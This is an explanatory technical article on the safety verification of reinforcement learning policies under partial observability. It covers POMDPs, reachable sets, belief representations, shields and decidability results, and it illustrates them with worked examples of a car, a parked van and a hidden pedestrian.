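# Safety verification of reinforcement learning policies under partial observability using reachability analysis

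## The problem and the basic terms

Safety verification of a learned policy is the attempt to prove that the policy will not cause certain outcomes, such as a collision. A policy is the rule an agent uses to turn observations into actions, and it is usually a neural network. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns by trial and error. It acts and receives numerical rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward. Reachability analysis, one of the main verification tools, computes every situation that the policy and its surroundings can get into and checks whether any of them is unsafe. Verification is harder when the policy acts on noisy or incomplete observations, as nearly every robot and car does.

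Suppose a learned policy is driving a car towards a van parked at the kerb, and the camera image is the same whether or not a pedestrian is standing behind the van. A policy without memory chooses its action from the current image alone, so it must brake in both situations or in neither, or, if it picks actions at random, brake with the same probability in both. Now suppose someone proves the car safe in a model where the policy receives the pedestrian's true position. In that model the car brakes if there is a pedestrian, drives on if there is none, and never hits anybody. Even a valid proof in that model proves nothing about the real car, because no sensor gives the policy the position of a hidden pedestrian.

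A similar case occurred in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. According to *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened an investigation by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, a child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and a driverless Waymo car struck her, causing minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings, reported by Land Line, give a slightly different account, in which the child had left the last of five cars queuing at an intersection and crossed between it and the car ahead. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution so near a school, which depends partly on its speed before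 anyone was visible. The geometry of the incident is relevant here whether or not the car's software resembles the policies discussed below.

### States, observations and the closed loop

The state is everything about the agent and its surroundings that matters for what happens next, whether or not the agent can see it. In the example it comprises the car's position and speed and the position of the pedestrian, if there is one. An observation is what the sensors deliver. The standard model that keeps the two apart is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Karl Johan Åström described the framework in 1965, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought it from operations research into artificial intelligence. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under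 Partial Observability*, write it as a tuple

$$\mathcal{M} = (S, I, Act, O, Z, P, R).$$

Here $S$ is a finite set of states, $I(s)$ the probability of starting in state $s$, $Act$ a finite set of actions and $Z$ a finite set of observations. $O(z \mid s)$ is the probability of observing $z$ in state $s$, $P(s' \mid s, a)$ the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, and $R(s,a)$ the reward for taking $a$ in $s$. The process is "Markov" because $P$ depends only on the present state and action.

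The van scene needs two states, one with the pedestrian and one without, and a single image $z$ with $O(z \mid s) = 1$ in both. Earlier observations can help tell the states apart. If the camera saw the pedestrian walk behind the van two seconds ago, a policy with memory can brake for this van and still pass the next one, where it saw no one. Good decisions in a POMDP therefore generally require the history of observations, which an agent can condense into a belief, a probability distribution over the states it may be in. Memory does not help if the pedestrian was behind the van all along, because the camera never saw them.

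The policy, sensors and surroundings form a closed loop, in which each action affects the next observation. For example, a car that slows down and moves away from the kerb sees past the van sooner than one that stays close to the parked cars. Testing the network on a fixed set of images is therefore a poor guide to safety, because the policy's actions help determine which images it receives. Stating a safety question about the closed loop also requires a failure set $F$, which contains the states the system must never enter, and a horizon $T$, the number of steps or length of time for which the guarantee must hold.

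### Three kinds of missing information

Measurement error is the mildest case. The sensors register the relevant object but measure it inaccurately, and an estimator (a program that combines successive measurements) can often estimate how large the error is. But Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, consider a controller that steps in when the system reaches the edge of an unsafe region, which the designer computed for exactly known states. If the controller relies on an estimated state, the true state may already be inside the region when the controller reacts. The error also changes as new measurements arrive, so a safety margin that is wide enough now may be too narrow later.

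An unseen object produces no measurement to correct. If a van hides a pedestrian from the camera, the policy receives neither the pedestrian's position nor any sign that a pedestrian is there. The camera's accuracy doesn't limit what may be behind the van, so an analysis has to get its limits from other facts, such as the size of the hidden area and the speed at which people run.

Even when a vehicle's sensors detect a person clearly, they cannot directly measure what that person intends to do. In the running example of *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026), a vehicle meets a person who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider and who may be heading for any of nine points along the road. The person's movements normally help narrow this down, but Hu's simulated opponent learned to move in ways that kept the vehicle from working out its type or destination, a difficulty that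 sensor noise does not pose. A car in traffic faces all of these gaps in information at once, and a proof that accounts for one does not account for the others.

### Reachable sets, forwards and backwards

Reachability analysis can start from where the system begins or from where it must not end up. Let $S_0$ be the set of possible starting states, and let $w$ stand for everything outside the policy's control during a run (sensor errors, the movements of other people), confined to a set $W$ of possibilities. Once the policy is fixed, $s_0$ and $w$ determine the state $s_t$ at every later time. The forward reachable set at time $t$ is

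$$\mathcal{R}_t = \{\, s_t : s_0 \in S_0,\ w \in W \,\},$$

that is, every state in which the closed loop can be at time $t$. The backward reachable tube is

$$\mathcal{B}_T = \{\, s_0 : s_t \in F \ \text{for some}\ w \in W \ \text{and some}\ t \le T \,\},$$

every starting state from which the system can enter the failure set within the horizon. The policy has to enter both computations in the form in which it will run, with observations as its input.

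Gupta and Hwang (2020), in *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, use forward and backward reachability in sequence. They first compute forwards from $S_0$. If that analysis does not show that the policy is safe, they compute backwards from the failure set and remove the resulting tube from $S_0$. The policy is safe from the remaining starting states, so an operator could still use it if it starts only from those. Their policies read the state directly. Under partial observability the restriction may be useless. For example, a car that cannot see behind a van cannot follow the instruction "start only when nobody is behind the van".

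The literature also uses "backward tube" in another sense. Paudel and Borquez define it as the set of states from which disturbances can force the system into failure despite the controller's best effort, whereas $\mathcal{B}_T$ above describes the failures that one particular policy does not prevent. For the same dynamics and disturbances, $\mathcal{B}_T$ contains their set, so a state outside their set can still be dangerous under a badly trained policy.

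### What a computed set can prove

For a neural network in a closed loop, the exact reachable set is rarely within reach. Most methods compute an over-approximation $\widehat{\mathcal{R}}_t$ instead, a set that contains $\mathcal{R}_t$ and usually more. Three verdicts are possible:

1. If $\widehat{\mathcal{R}}_t$ and $F$ are disjoint for every $t$ up to the horizon, the system is safe.
2. If $\widehat{\mathcal{R}}_t$ lies wholly inside $F$ for some $t$, there is a violation, since every run is in the failure set at that time.
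3. If $\widehat{\mathcal{R}}_t$ lies partly in $F$ at some time, and wholly inside it at none, the computation gives no answer.

Some invented numbers show why the last verdict is unavoidable. A car starts with its front bumper between 0 and 1 m along the road and holds a constant speed between 4 and 5 m/s, so after two seconds the bumper is between 8 and 11 m. Suppose the analysis rounds outwards and returns 7.5 to 12.5 m, and the car fails if its bumper is beyond a certain line at that instant. If the line is at 13 m, the car is safe at that instant, and if it is at 7 m, a violation is certain. The computed range overlaps the failure set both when the line is at 12 m, which no real run crosses, and when it is at 10 m, which some real runs do cross, so the range alone can't distinguish these two cases.

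Gupta and Hwang call a policy unsafe as soon as the forward tube touches the unsafe region. This is correct only if the computed tube is exact; otherwise, the policy has merely not been shown to be safe. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reports a violation when the reachable set lies inside the unsafe set. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a single failing case is already a violation. When the bounds are too coarse to decide, the usual remedy is to split the starting region into smaller pieces and analyse each separately. This tightens the bounds, but in the worst case the number of pieces grows exponentially.

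A method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe, provided its model is right. It is complete if it always reaches a decision. Over-approximation makes a method sound but incomplete, because the method sometimes cannot decide whether the system is safe. The model deserves as much attention as the mathematics, because a proof covers only what the model includes. If $S_0$ contains no state with a pedestrian behind the van, a sound method can prove the car safe even if the car would hit a pedestrian who stepped out from there.

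### One decision or a whole run

In their survey, Marzari and colleagues classify verification methods along three axes: whether the method is formal or probabilistic, whether it covers one step or many, and how strong a guarantee it gives. The number of steps matters most here. One-step verification takes a set of inputs, such as all the lidar readings within a given error of a nominal reading, and checks whether the network could choose a forbidden action for any of them. In the survey's example, an obstacle is directly ahead of a robot, and the property to prove is that no reading in the set leads the robot to choose "forward". This check requires no model of the surroundings. Multi-step verification does require one, because it checks whether any run of the closed loop can reach the failure set.

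A policy can pass a one-step check and still fail a multi-step one. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, its brakes slow it by 5 m/s every second, and a pedestrian appears 6 m ahead. The policy brakes at once, and would do so for every slightly distorted version of the image, so it passes the one-step check. But the car needs 10 m to stop and hits the pedestrian at about 6.3 m/s. The policy's mistake was approaching the van at that speed, although each decision looked harmless at the time. Most available tools check single decisions, and only three entries in the survey's table of methods are multi-step. Marzari and colleagues attribute the scarcity of multi-step tools to the computation required, since the set of possible situations grows quickly along a run.

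A probabilistic safety guarantee can apply to each moment or to the whole horizon. If a policy has a 99% chance of being safe at each of 100 steps, and failures at different steps are independent, its chance of staying safe through all 100 is about 37%. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) distinguishes the two guarantees and establishes the one for each moment, but leaves the one for the whole horizon open.

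### Checking a finished policy or correcting it as it acts

All of the checks above can take place after training and before use, without changing the policy. For example, *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) computes guaranteed bounds on a trained policy's outputs when the observations have limited error. The alternative is to intervene during operation. A shield uses a finite model of the surroundings to block actions that could lead to a violation. In continuous systems, a safety filter replaces a proposed action with a safer one when the system is near the edge of the safe set.

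Intervention can make a mediocre policy safe without retraining. But the proof must then cover both the policy and the component that overrides it, and that component observes no more than the policy does. If the policy can't detect whether someone is behind the van, a filter that needs this information can't either. Verification, with or without intervention, also differs from synthesis, which constructs a policy that is both safe and good at its task. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) treats verification and synthesis as two parts of one problem. It accepts an approximately optimal policy but requires verified safety at the chosen tolerance.

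### Why returns and test drives are not enough

Reinforcement learning scores a policy by its return, which is the sum of rewards over a run (usually with later rewards counting for less). A high average return does not show that a policy is safe, even when collisions carry a large penalty. Suppose that passing the van at full speed earns 10 points, slowing down earns 8, and a collision scores −1,000. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a fraction $p$ of such vans, and the car hits her unless it has slowed, full speed earns $10 - 1010p$ on average. The policy that sometimes hits pedestrians therefore scores higher whenever fewer than one van in 505 hides a pedestrian who steps out. A larger penalty lowers this threshold but does not remove it. In experiments by Carr and colleagues, even fully trained agents sometimes acted unsafely without a shield to restrain them.

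Test drives must cover long distances to measure safety because serious crashes are rare. Waymo (2026) estimates that a typical human driver would have been involved in about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the 5.4 million miles that its cars had driven in Atlanta, or one per 4.5 million miles. At a constant crash rate, a fleet would have to drive some 13.5 million miles without any such crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. Large fleets can drive that far. Quartz (2026) reports over 220 million Waymo miles up to March 2026, with 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers on the same routes, though only on roads that the company had mapped beforehand. Such figures are good evidence about average risk on those roads, but they cannot establish that no combination of van, speed and pedestrian ends in a collision, and they are weak evidence about a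 policy that has not yet been used on the road. Simulation is cheaper than driving, but no finite number of simulated runs can cover every point in a continuous set of starting states, whereas a reachable set covers them all, within the limits of its model.

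## Representing what the policy cannot see

Analysing a policy that sees only part of the state requires a record of what the unseen part could be, and a rule for updating that record after each action and observation. The record may be a probability for every state, a list of possible states, a region of space, or the numbers inside a neural network. This choice limits what can be proved. Proving that a car never hits a pedestrian requires different information from proving that it does so with probability below 1%, and some widely used records support neither proof.

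### Exact beliefs

An exact belief $b$ stores a probability $b(s)$ for every state $s$. After action $a$ and observation $z$, Bayes' rule turns $b$ into

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(z \mid s') \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\sum_{s''} O(z \mid s'') \sum_{s} P(s'' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}.$$

The sum over $s$ applies the transition model to the old probabilities. The factor $O(z \mid s')$ gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and the denominator rescales the results so that they add up to one. The belief is a sufficient statistic for the history, so an agent that has the belief can discard the history and still act optimally, as Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) explain in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*.

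Now give the parked van windows, through which a detector sometimes picks out a person standing behind it. Suppose that a pedestrian stands behind one such van in ten. The detector reports her in 80% of frames when she is there, and reports someone in 5% of frames when nobody is. She stands still, so only the observations change the belief. After one frame without a detection, the probability that she is there is

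$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.20}{0.10 \times 0.20 + 0.90 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.020}{0.875} \approx 0.023,$$

and a second such frame brings it down to about 0.005. A detection in the first frame would have raised it to 0.64. Without the windows, the likelihoods cancel and the belief stays at 0.10 however long the camera looks.

In the worst case, if she is there and the car drives on, she steps out and the car hits her. The believed probability that she is there then equals the probability of a collision if the car drives on. A 1% limit on this probability forbids driving on after one empty frame but permits it after two, whereas a requirement that the car never hit her forbids it in both cases.

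An exact belief supports both kinds of claim if the transition and observation probabilities are correct. Carr and colleagues call knowing these probabilities a strong assumption. Even with two states there are infinitely many possible beliefs, and with continuous states the sums become integrals that a computer can rarely evaluate exactly.

### Belief supports

The belief support $B$ drops the numbers and keeps only the set of states with probability above zero. Its update is

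$$B' = \{\, s' : O(z \mid s') > 0 \text{ and } P(s' \mid s, a) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B \,\}.$$

In the van example, the support remains {pedestrian, nobody} even after a hundred frames without a detection, because a detector that misses 20% of the time can in principle miss every time. Only an observation that would be impossible if she were there would remove the pedestrian from the support, such as seeing nobody with a sensor that never misses and has a clear view of the whole space.

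A short calculation shows why this is enough for guarantees with probability one. Fix a policy that reads only observations, and let $\Pr_s(F)$ be the probability of ever entering the failure set $F$ from state $s$. From a belief $b$ the probability is the weighted average

$$\Pr\nolimits_b(F) = \sum_s b(s)\,\Pr\nolimits_s(F).$$

No term is negative, so the total is zero exactly when $\Pr_s(F) = 0$ for every state in the support. Changing the weights can't affect this as long as they stay positive. The same reasoning applies to a goal that the agent must reach with probability one, since an average of probabilities equals one only if each of them does. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, state as a lemma that if some policy can give the guarantee from one belief, some policy can give it from any belief with the same support. This doesn't hold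 for a threshold such as 1%, since the beliefs 0.023 and 0.005 have the same support but lie on opposite sides of it.

Tracking the support also requires a less detailed model. Carr and colleagues update it using only the graph of the POMDP, which shows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. A proof that something never happens still requires the model to include every transition that can really occur. If the model omits a shop door through which people reach the space behind the van, the support permanently rules out a pedestrian there once the car has seen the space empty, and a proof based on it can be wrong. Including a transition that cannot occur only makes the safety analysis more cautious, but it can invalidate a proof that the agent reaches a goal, because the route to the goal may not exist.

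A model with $n$ states has up to $2^n - 1$ supports, which is one reason why shields built on them are limited to small finite models. An accurate support also doesn't show which action is safe, and the unshielded agents of Carr and colleagues made unsafe choices even with the support as an extra input.

The support does not contain enough information to verify some long-run goals. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two states, $q_0$ and $q_1$, and an observation that is always the same. The system starts in $q_0$ and reaches $q_1$ with probability one, while the goal is to stop visiting $q_1$ from some point onwards. The probability of still being in $q_0$ shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, so the support remains $\{q_0, q_1\}$ for ever, and an analysis of supports can declare the goal achieved when it is certain to fail. Belly and colleagues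 show that the problem eases in systems where the agent keeps regaining full knowledge of the state, since a support with one member contains as much information as the belief. In one of their models, which has $n+2$ states, regaining that knowledge takes at least $2^n - 1$ steps. The support is reliable for plain collision avoidance, which is not a goal of this kind.

### Bounded sets of possible states

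In continuous systems the counterpart of a support is a region $X_t$ that contains the true state. Let $f$ be the dynamics, with a disturbance $w$ from a set $W$, and let the sensor return $h(x)$ plus an error from a set $V$. The region after the next measurement is

$$X_{t+1} = \{ f(x,a,w) : x \in X_t,\ w \in W \} \cap \{ x : z_{t+1} - h(x) \in V \}.$$

For example, a cyclist is between 20 and 22 m ahead of a waiting car and rides away at 2 to 6 m/s. Half a second later, she is between 21 and 25 m ahead. A sensor whose error is at most 1.5 m reads 24 m, which puts her between 22.5 and 25.5 m ahead. Together, the two ranges place her between 22.5 and 25 m ahead. If no position in that range leads to a collision, there will be none. But the range assigns no probabilities to the positions inside it, so if a few of them are dangerous, it can't show that the probability of a collision is below,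 say, 1%.

The exact regions soon take awkward shapes, so practical methods enclose them in simpler ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Observer-Based Safety Monitoring of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Networks*, use an interval observer, which computes a lower and an upper bound for every state variable and corrects both with each measurement. They choose the corrections so that the distance from each bound to the true state, which starts nonnegative, stays nonnegative. Because the system contains a neural network, they add two auxiliary networks whose outputs bracket that of the original. The guarantee assumes known limits on the starting state, the inputs and the nonlinear part of the dynamics. They tested the observer in a simulation of a car's lateral control. Their measurements are incomplete but contain no noise.

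*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses data to bound the error of a camera with a neural detector, because nobody can derive the largest possible error from physics. Conformal prediction measures the detector's errors on held-out examples and picks a bound that a new error from the same distribution will stay within with a chosen probability. Errors vary considerably with the state of the system, so separate bounds for different states are less conservative than one bound for all. A conclusion from these bounds that the system never reaches an unsafe state holds only with the chosen probability.

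A violated bound may go undetected. If the cyclist was at 21.5 m, the reading of 24 m was off by 2.5 m and the computed range excludes her, but nothing in the calculation indicates the error. The error is detectable only when the two ranges do not overlap.

### Gaussian and particle beliefs

A Gaussian belief stores a mean and a covariance matrix, which describes the spread. If the dynamics are linear and all noise is Gaussian, the Kalman filter keeps the belief exact in this form. In one dimension, with predicted mean $m$ and variance $p$, and a measurement $z$ with variance $r$, the update is

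$$K = \frac{p}{p+r}, \qquad m' = m + K(z - m), \qquad p' = (1-K)\,p.$$

With $m = 23$ and $p = r = 1$, a reading of 24 m gives a mean of 23.5 m and a variance of 0.5. A reading of 30 m gives the same variance, because $z$ does not appear in the formula for $p'$. The filter's estimated uncertainty therefore falls even when the measurement contradicts the prediction.

A Gaussian belief can support a claim that the probability of collision is below a threshold, but not that collision is impossible, because its density is positive everywhere. Cutting the curve off at three standard deviations leaves out about 0.3% of the probability. A single Gaussian also represents distinct alternatives poorly. If a pedestrian is at one end of the van or the other, the mean falls between the two ends, where she is not. For nonlinear systems, engineers use approximate filters, and a safety proof must then account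 for the filters' errors. *Efficient Planning under Uncertainty with Macro-actions* (2014) restricts its formal analysis to the linear-Gaussian case and leaves the error of approximate filtering to future work.

Particle filters represent the belief with a set of sample states instead of a Gaussian, so the belief can take any shape. In the common version, which *Conditional Deep Generative Models for Belief State Planning* (2025) describes, the filter moves each of $N$ particles through the transition model, weights it by the likelihood of the new observation, and draws $N$ new particles in proportion to the weights. The weakness is depletion, in which a few particles end up with nearly all the weight. Depletion gets worse with more state variables and longer histories.

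In the van example, depletion can make the filter lose the pedestrian. *Simplifying Complex Observation Models in Continuous POMDP Planning with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) used 250 particles in its experiments. With that many particles and a prior of 0.10, about 25 contain a pedestrian at first, about six after one empty frame, and about one after two. Even if the filter drew 250 fresh particles from the exact belief at that point, there would be a 29% chance that none contained her. Once no particle contains her, later observations cannot restore her, because the filter only moves, weights and copies the particles it has. If the detector then fires twice, the exact belief rises from 0.005 to 0.07 and then to 0.56, while the depleted filter stays at zero. Injecting new particles that fit the recent observations can repair this if the designer has a way to generate them.

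The particles are a sample of the support and may miss part of it, so a collision may be possible even when no particle collides. The guarantees proved for particle beliefs are therefore statistical. Many concern reward, including the following two, which do not bound collisions. *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* (2022) shows that a planner working on particles can estimate each action's expected return to within a stated error, with a stated probability. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) bounds the reward lost through four causes: errors in the learned model, too few particles, too few simulated futures, and a planning shortcut that treats the state as known when looking ahead.

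Planners can also place a safety constraint directly on the particles, for instance that at least 95% of them stay clear of obstacles. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) points out that such a constraint can hold while some particles are inside an obstacle. Its method removes those particles before simulating the next step, so later steps start only from states in which the robot has not collided.

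### The memory vector of a recurrent network

Most policies trained by reinforcement learning compute no belief. A recurrent network updates a memory vector $h_t$ at each step with a learned function, $h_t = u(h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, z_t)$. The belief update has the same form, with Bayes' rule in place of $u$, and this similarity has led some authors to call the memory a belief state. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) do so in *Incorporating Recurrent Reinforcement Learning into Model Predictive Control for Faster Adaption*, where they train a network to adjust a driving controller to changes such as slippery tyres. Their training rewards good driving and accurate prediction of the car's motion, but nothing in it makes the vector a probability distribution.

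Lambrechts and colleagues trained several kinds of recurrent network to predict returns and estimated the mutual information between the memory vector and the belief, which is the amount of information, in bits, that one contains about the other. In one task, an agent must walk down a corridor of 50 cells and turn at the junction in the direction given by a sign shown only at the start. A perfect memory would contain 6.67 bits about the belief. The best networks reached about 6.5, and none with fewer than 5 bits achieved the maximum return. Training on reward alone can therefore produce something close to a belief filter, at least in small tasks.

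In the same experiments, when Lambrechts and colleagues added variables that had no effect on reward, information about them faded from the memory during training. A driving policy that rarely met a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van might lose track of hidden pedestrians in the same way, though nobody tested that case. The measurements came mainly from histories that the trained policy produced. With more random actions, the memory still contained information about the belief, but less of it.

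Mutual information is an average over histories, so a high value can't rule out a rare history after which the vector holds no information about the pedestrian. The vector's entries also aren't probabilities such as 0.023 or 0.005. An engineer could train a second network to translate the vector into probabilities, but a proof would then need a bound on that network's errors. The memory vector alone can't support an absolute claim or a claim about a probability threshold, and verification has to treat it as part of the system under analysis, as a later section describes.

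### Finite-state controllers

A finite-state controller has a memory with finitely many values, called nodes. One table gives the action for each node and observation, and another gives the next node. In the van example, three nodes could count consecutive empty frames (none, one, two or more). The car would drive on only at the third node, and any detection would reset the count. This controller computes no probability, but it drives on after two empty frames, which is when the exact belief falls below 1%.

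It does so only for that history. A detection followed by two empty frames leads to the same node, but with a belief of 0.07. The controller has merged two histories that call for different actions.

An analyst can find such mistakes because the controller and a finite POMDP together form a Markov chain, in which each state pairs a system state with a controller node. A model with 1,000 states and a controller with three nodes give at most 3,000 pairs, and standard algorithms compute the probability of reaching failure from each. The analyst can then check whether failure is impossible or whether its probability stays below a threshold, even though the controller stores no belief.

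The difficulty is that a good controller may need many nodes. For reaching a goal with probability one while never entering a bad state, Junges and colleagues note that the memory may have to be exponential in the number of states. For some of the long-run goals discussed above, no finite number of nodes is enough, and *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) gives an example.

### Predictions in place of states

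A predictive state representation stores the probabilities of tests instead of using hidden states. A test is a sequence of future actions and observations. For example, the representation might store the probability that the detector stays silent and then fires if the car waits for two frames. After each step, the new prediction for a test is the probability of the actual observation followed by that test, divided by the probability of the observation alone.

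In the van example, the probability of no detection in the first frame is 0.875, and the probability of no detection followed by a detection is $0.10 \times 0.20 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 \approx 0.059$. After an empty first frame, the probability of a detection in the next is therefore $0.059 / 0.875 \approx 0.067$. An agent could have learned both of the probabilities in this ratio by counting frames, without any notion of a pedestrian. However, getting from 0.067 back to the belief of 0.023 requires the detector's miss and false alarm rates. A safety claim is about pedestrians, so it still needs these rates to link observations to states.

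In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Tensor Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) build a safe learning method on such predictions. They represent the distribution of future observations as a point in a space of functions and learn the update from data by regression, which avoids computing likelihoods. In the abstract they claim safety "almost surely", which normally means with probability one, but their main theorem gives a weaker guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training data, the expected sum of risks over a fixed number of steps exceeds the permitted level by at most $\varepsilon$. If a collision has risk 1 and the permitted level is zero, the collision probability is then at most $\varepsilon$. More data can shrink this bound, but the theorem does not make it zero.

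The theorem also assumes that the distribution of observations determines the distribution of states. A windowless van violates this assumption for any single image, because the image looks the same whether or not a pedestrian is behind the van. Only a test long enough for the pedestrian to step out distinguishes the two states, and by then the prediction may come too late for the car to brake.

### Detection errors that repeat

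The drop from 0.023 to 0.005 assumed that the detector's errors in the two frames were independent. Suppose instead that it misses the pedestrian because her coat matches the wall behind her, and that the next frames show the same coat and wall. If the detector's output repeats, the later frames add no new information, and the correct probability stays at 0.023. But the filter counts the same evidence again in each frame, so its computed probability falls to 0.005, then 0.001, and after five frames to about 1 in 22,000. The car drives on even though the actual risk is above the 1% limit. This error does not affect the support, which still contains the pedestrian.

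Errors can mislead the filter even if they do not repeat exactly. Suppose the 80% detection rate is an average of 95% in daylight and 35% at dusk, with a quarter of the journeys at dusk. After two empty frames at dusk, the probability that an object is present is 0.049, ten times what the filter reports. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) replaces the camera and network with error rates measured on a representative set of images, and assumes that the distribution of inputs stays fixed over time. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) estimates the rates separately for each environmental condition, which accounts for the lower detection rate at dusk if dusk is one of the conditions included.

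Measured rates are uncertain as well. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, warn that a model which treats them as exact may judge an unsafe system to be safe. They instead use intervals wide enough to cover both the limited data and the variation within each cell of the discretised state space, and prove that the resulting safety estimate is a lower bound with high probability. In a simulated automatic braking system with YOLO11, a widely used object detector, their estimates were cautious, while those of simpler methods were not. The width of the interval can decide the verdict. If the van's detector might have a rate as low as 70%, two empty frames leave a 1.1% probability that the pedestrian is there, and the car is not allowed to drive on. An interval from 70% to 85% still doesn't describe a detector that misses the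 pedestrian in every later frame once it has missed her in one.

Nobody can check the filter against the truth on the road because, as *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) notes, the truth about whether an object exists is not available while the system runs. Monitors have to look for indirect signs of error, such as disagreement between redundant sensors or objects that flicker in and out from frame to frame. Checking for flicker does not help with the pedestrian in the matching coat, because a detector that misses her in every frame gives consistent output.

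## Exact checks and shields in small finite models

Belief supports and finite-state controllers make it possible to answer some safety questions about a finite POMDP exactly, but other similar-looking questions have no general solution.

### What a computer can decide

The usual safety requirement in this literature is a reach-avoid specification. It names a set of states called AVOID, which is the failure set, and a set of goal states called REACH. A policy $\pi$ satisfies the specification from a belief $b$ if

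$$\Pr\nolimits_b^\pi(\mathrm{AVOID}) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr\nolimits_b^\pi(\mathrm{REACH}) = 1.$$

The second condition is needed because a robot that never moves is often safe but useless. The condition sets no deadline, and it requires probability one, which is slightly weaker than certainty. For example, a robot whose every step fails with probability 0.1 could in principle keep failing forever, but the probability of that is zero.

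An engineer might instead ask only for a policy that stays out of the failure set with a probability above some threshold $\alpha$. Although this requirement is weaker, it makes the problem harder. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1999 proof by Madani, Hanks and Condon that the problem is undecidable, which means no algorithm can take an arbitrary POMDP and threshold and always determine in finite time whether such a policy exists.

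An algorithm can still find a policy that stays safe with probability above $\alpha$ when one exists. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if any policy meets this threshold, some finite-state controller does too. Let $W$ be the set of beliefs from which some policy can stay safe with probability one. They show that a run has probability zero of avoiding both failure and $W$ forever, so a policy that is safe with probability above $\alpha$ must reach $W$ with probability above $\alpha$. The probability of having reached $W$ therefore exceeds $\alpha$ after some finite number of steps $d$. A controller can copy the policy for $d$ steps and then, once in $W$, switch to a policy that is safe with probability one, which needs only finite memory. A program can therefore check all finite-state controllers in order of size and stop at the first that passes. If none exists, the program may run forever,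 and its user cannot distinguish this from a long search that will succeed.

Checking a single controller is easy by comparison, since it only means analysing the finite Markov chain described earlier. The main cases are:

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Does this finite-state controller meet a safety threshold? | Polynomial time |
| Can some memoryless policy satisfy a reach-avoid specification? | NP-complete |
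| Can any policy satisfy a reach-avoid specification? | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can any policy meet a threshold within a fixed number of steps? | Decidable |
| Can any policy meet a safety threshold over unlimited time? | Undecidable |

No known method solves an NP-complete problem quickly in every case, and any method for an EXPTIME-complete problem takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the model in the worst case. The first row applies to a finished policy if that policy is a finite-state controller. A trained network usually isn't one, so the next section describes how to extract a controller from a network.

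### A row of five cells

A robot stands in a corridor of five cells, numbered from left to right. Cell 5 is a hazard and cell 1 holds a charging dock. The robot starts in cell 2 or 3 without knowing which, and it has no sensors. It can wait, go left, which always works, or go right, which sometimes fails and leaves it where it was. Two moves to the right change the belief support as follows:

$$\{2,3\} \xrightarrow{\text{right}} \{2,3,4\} \xrightarrow{\text{right}} \{2,3,4,5\}.$$

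The first move is safe. The second could put the robot in the hazard, so a shield has to block it, even if the robot is still in cell 2. Suppose that "right" works 90% of the time and that the two starting cells are equally likely. Two moves to the right would then end in the hazard with probability $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.405$. If "right" worked only 1% of the time, the probability would be 0.00005, but the shield would still block the second move. The robot can still wait or go left. Three steps to the left bring it to the dock from anywhere in $\{2,3,4\}$.

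If we add a lamp that lights only in cell 4, the support after the first "right" shrinks to $\{4\}$ if the lamp is lit and to $\{2,3\}$ if it is dark. Since $\{2,3\}$ is also the starting support, the shield lets the robot keep going right for as long as the lamp stays dark. When the lamp lights, the shield blocks "right", and a step left changes the support to $\{3\}$.

The shield permits the second "right" when the lamp is dark only because the lamp always lights in cell 4. If the lamp fails there even once in a thousand times, darkness no longer rules out cell 4, the support after the first "right" is $\{2,3,4\}$ again, and the shield blocks the second. False alarms restrict the robot less. If the lamp sometimes lights in cells 2 and 3 as well, but always lights in cell 4, the support is still $\{2,3\}$ whenever the lamp is dark, so the shield blocks the second "right" only after an alarm.

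### Computing the winning region

Junges and colleagues call a support winning if some policy satisfies the specification from it. They call a set of winning supports a winning region. In the corridor without a lamp, 15 of the 31 non-empty sets of cells leave out cell 5, and each of these is a winning support because the robot can always go left.

A program could list 31 sets, but larger models can have far more. One of the mazes that Junges and colleagues tested has 37 states and about 1.1 billion supports. (This is below the limit of $2^{37}-1$, or about 137 billion, because all states in a support must fit the latest observation.) Another of their models has 816 states and about $7.7 \times 10^{25}$ supports. Junges and colleagues save space by storing only the largest winning supports, because every non-empty subset of a winning support is also winning. For example, a robot that can win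 without knowing whether it is in cell 2 or 3 can also win when it knows.

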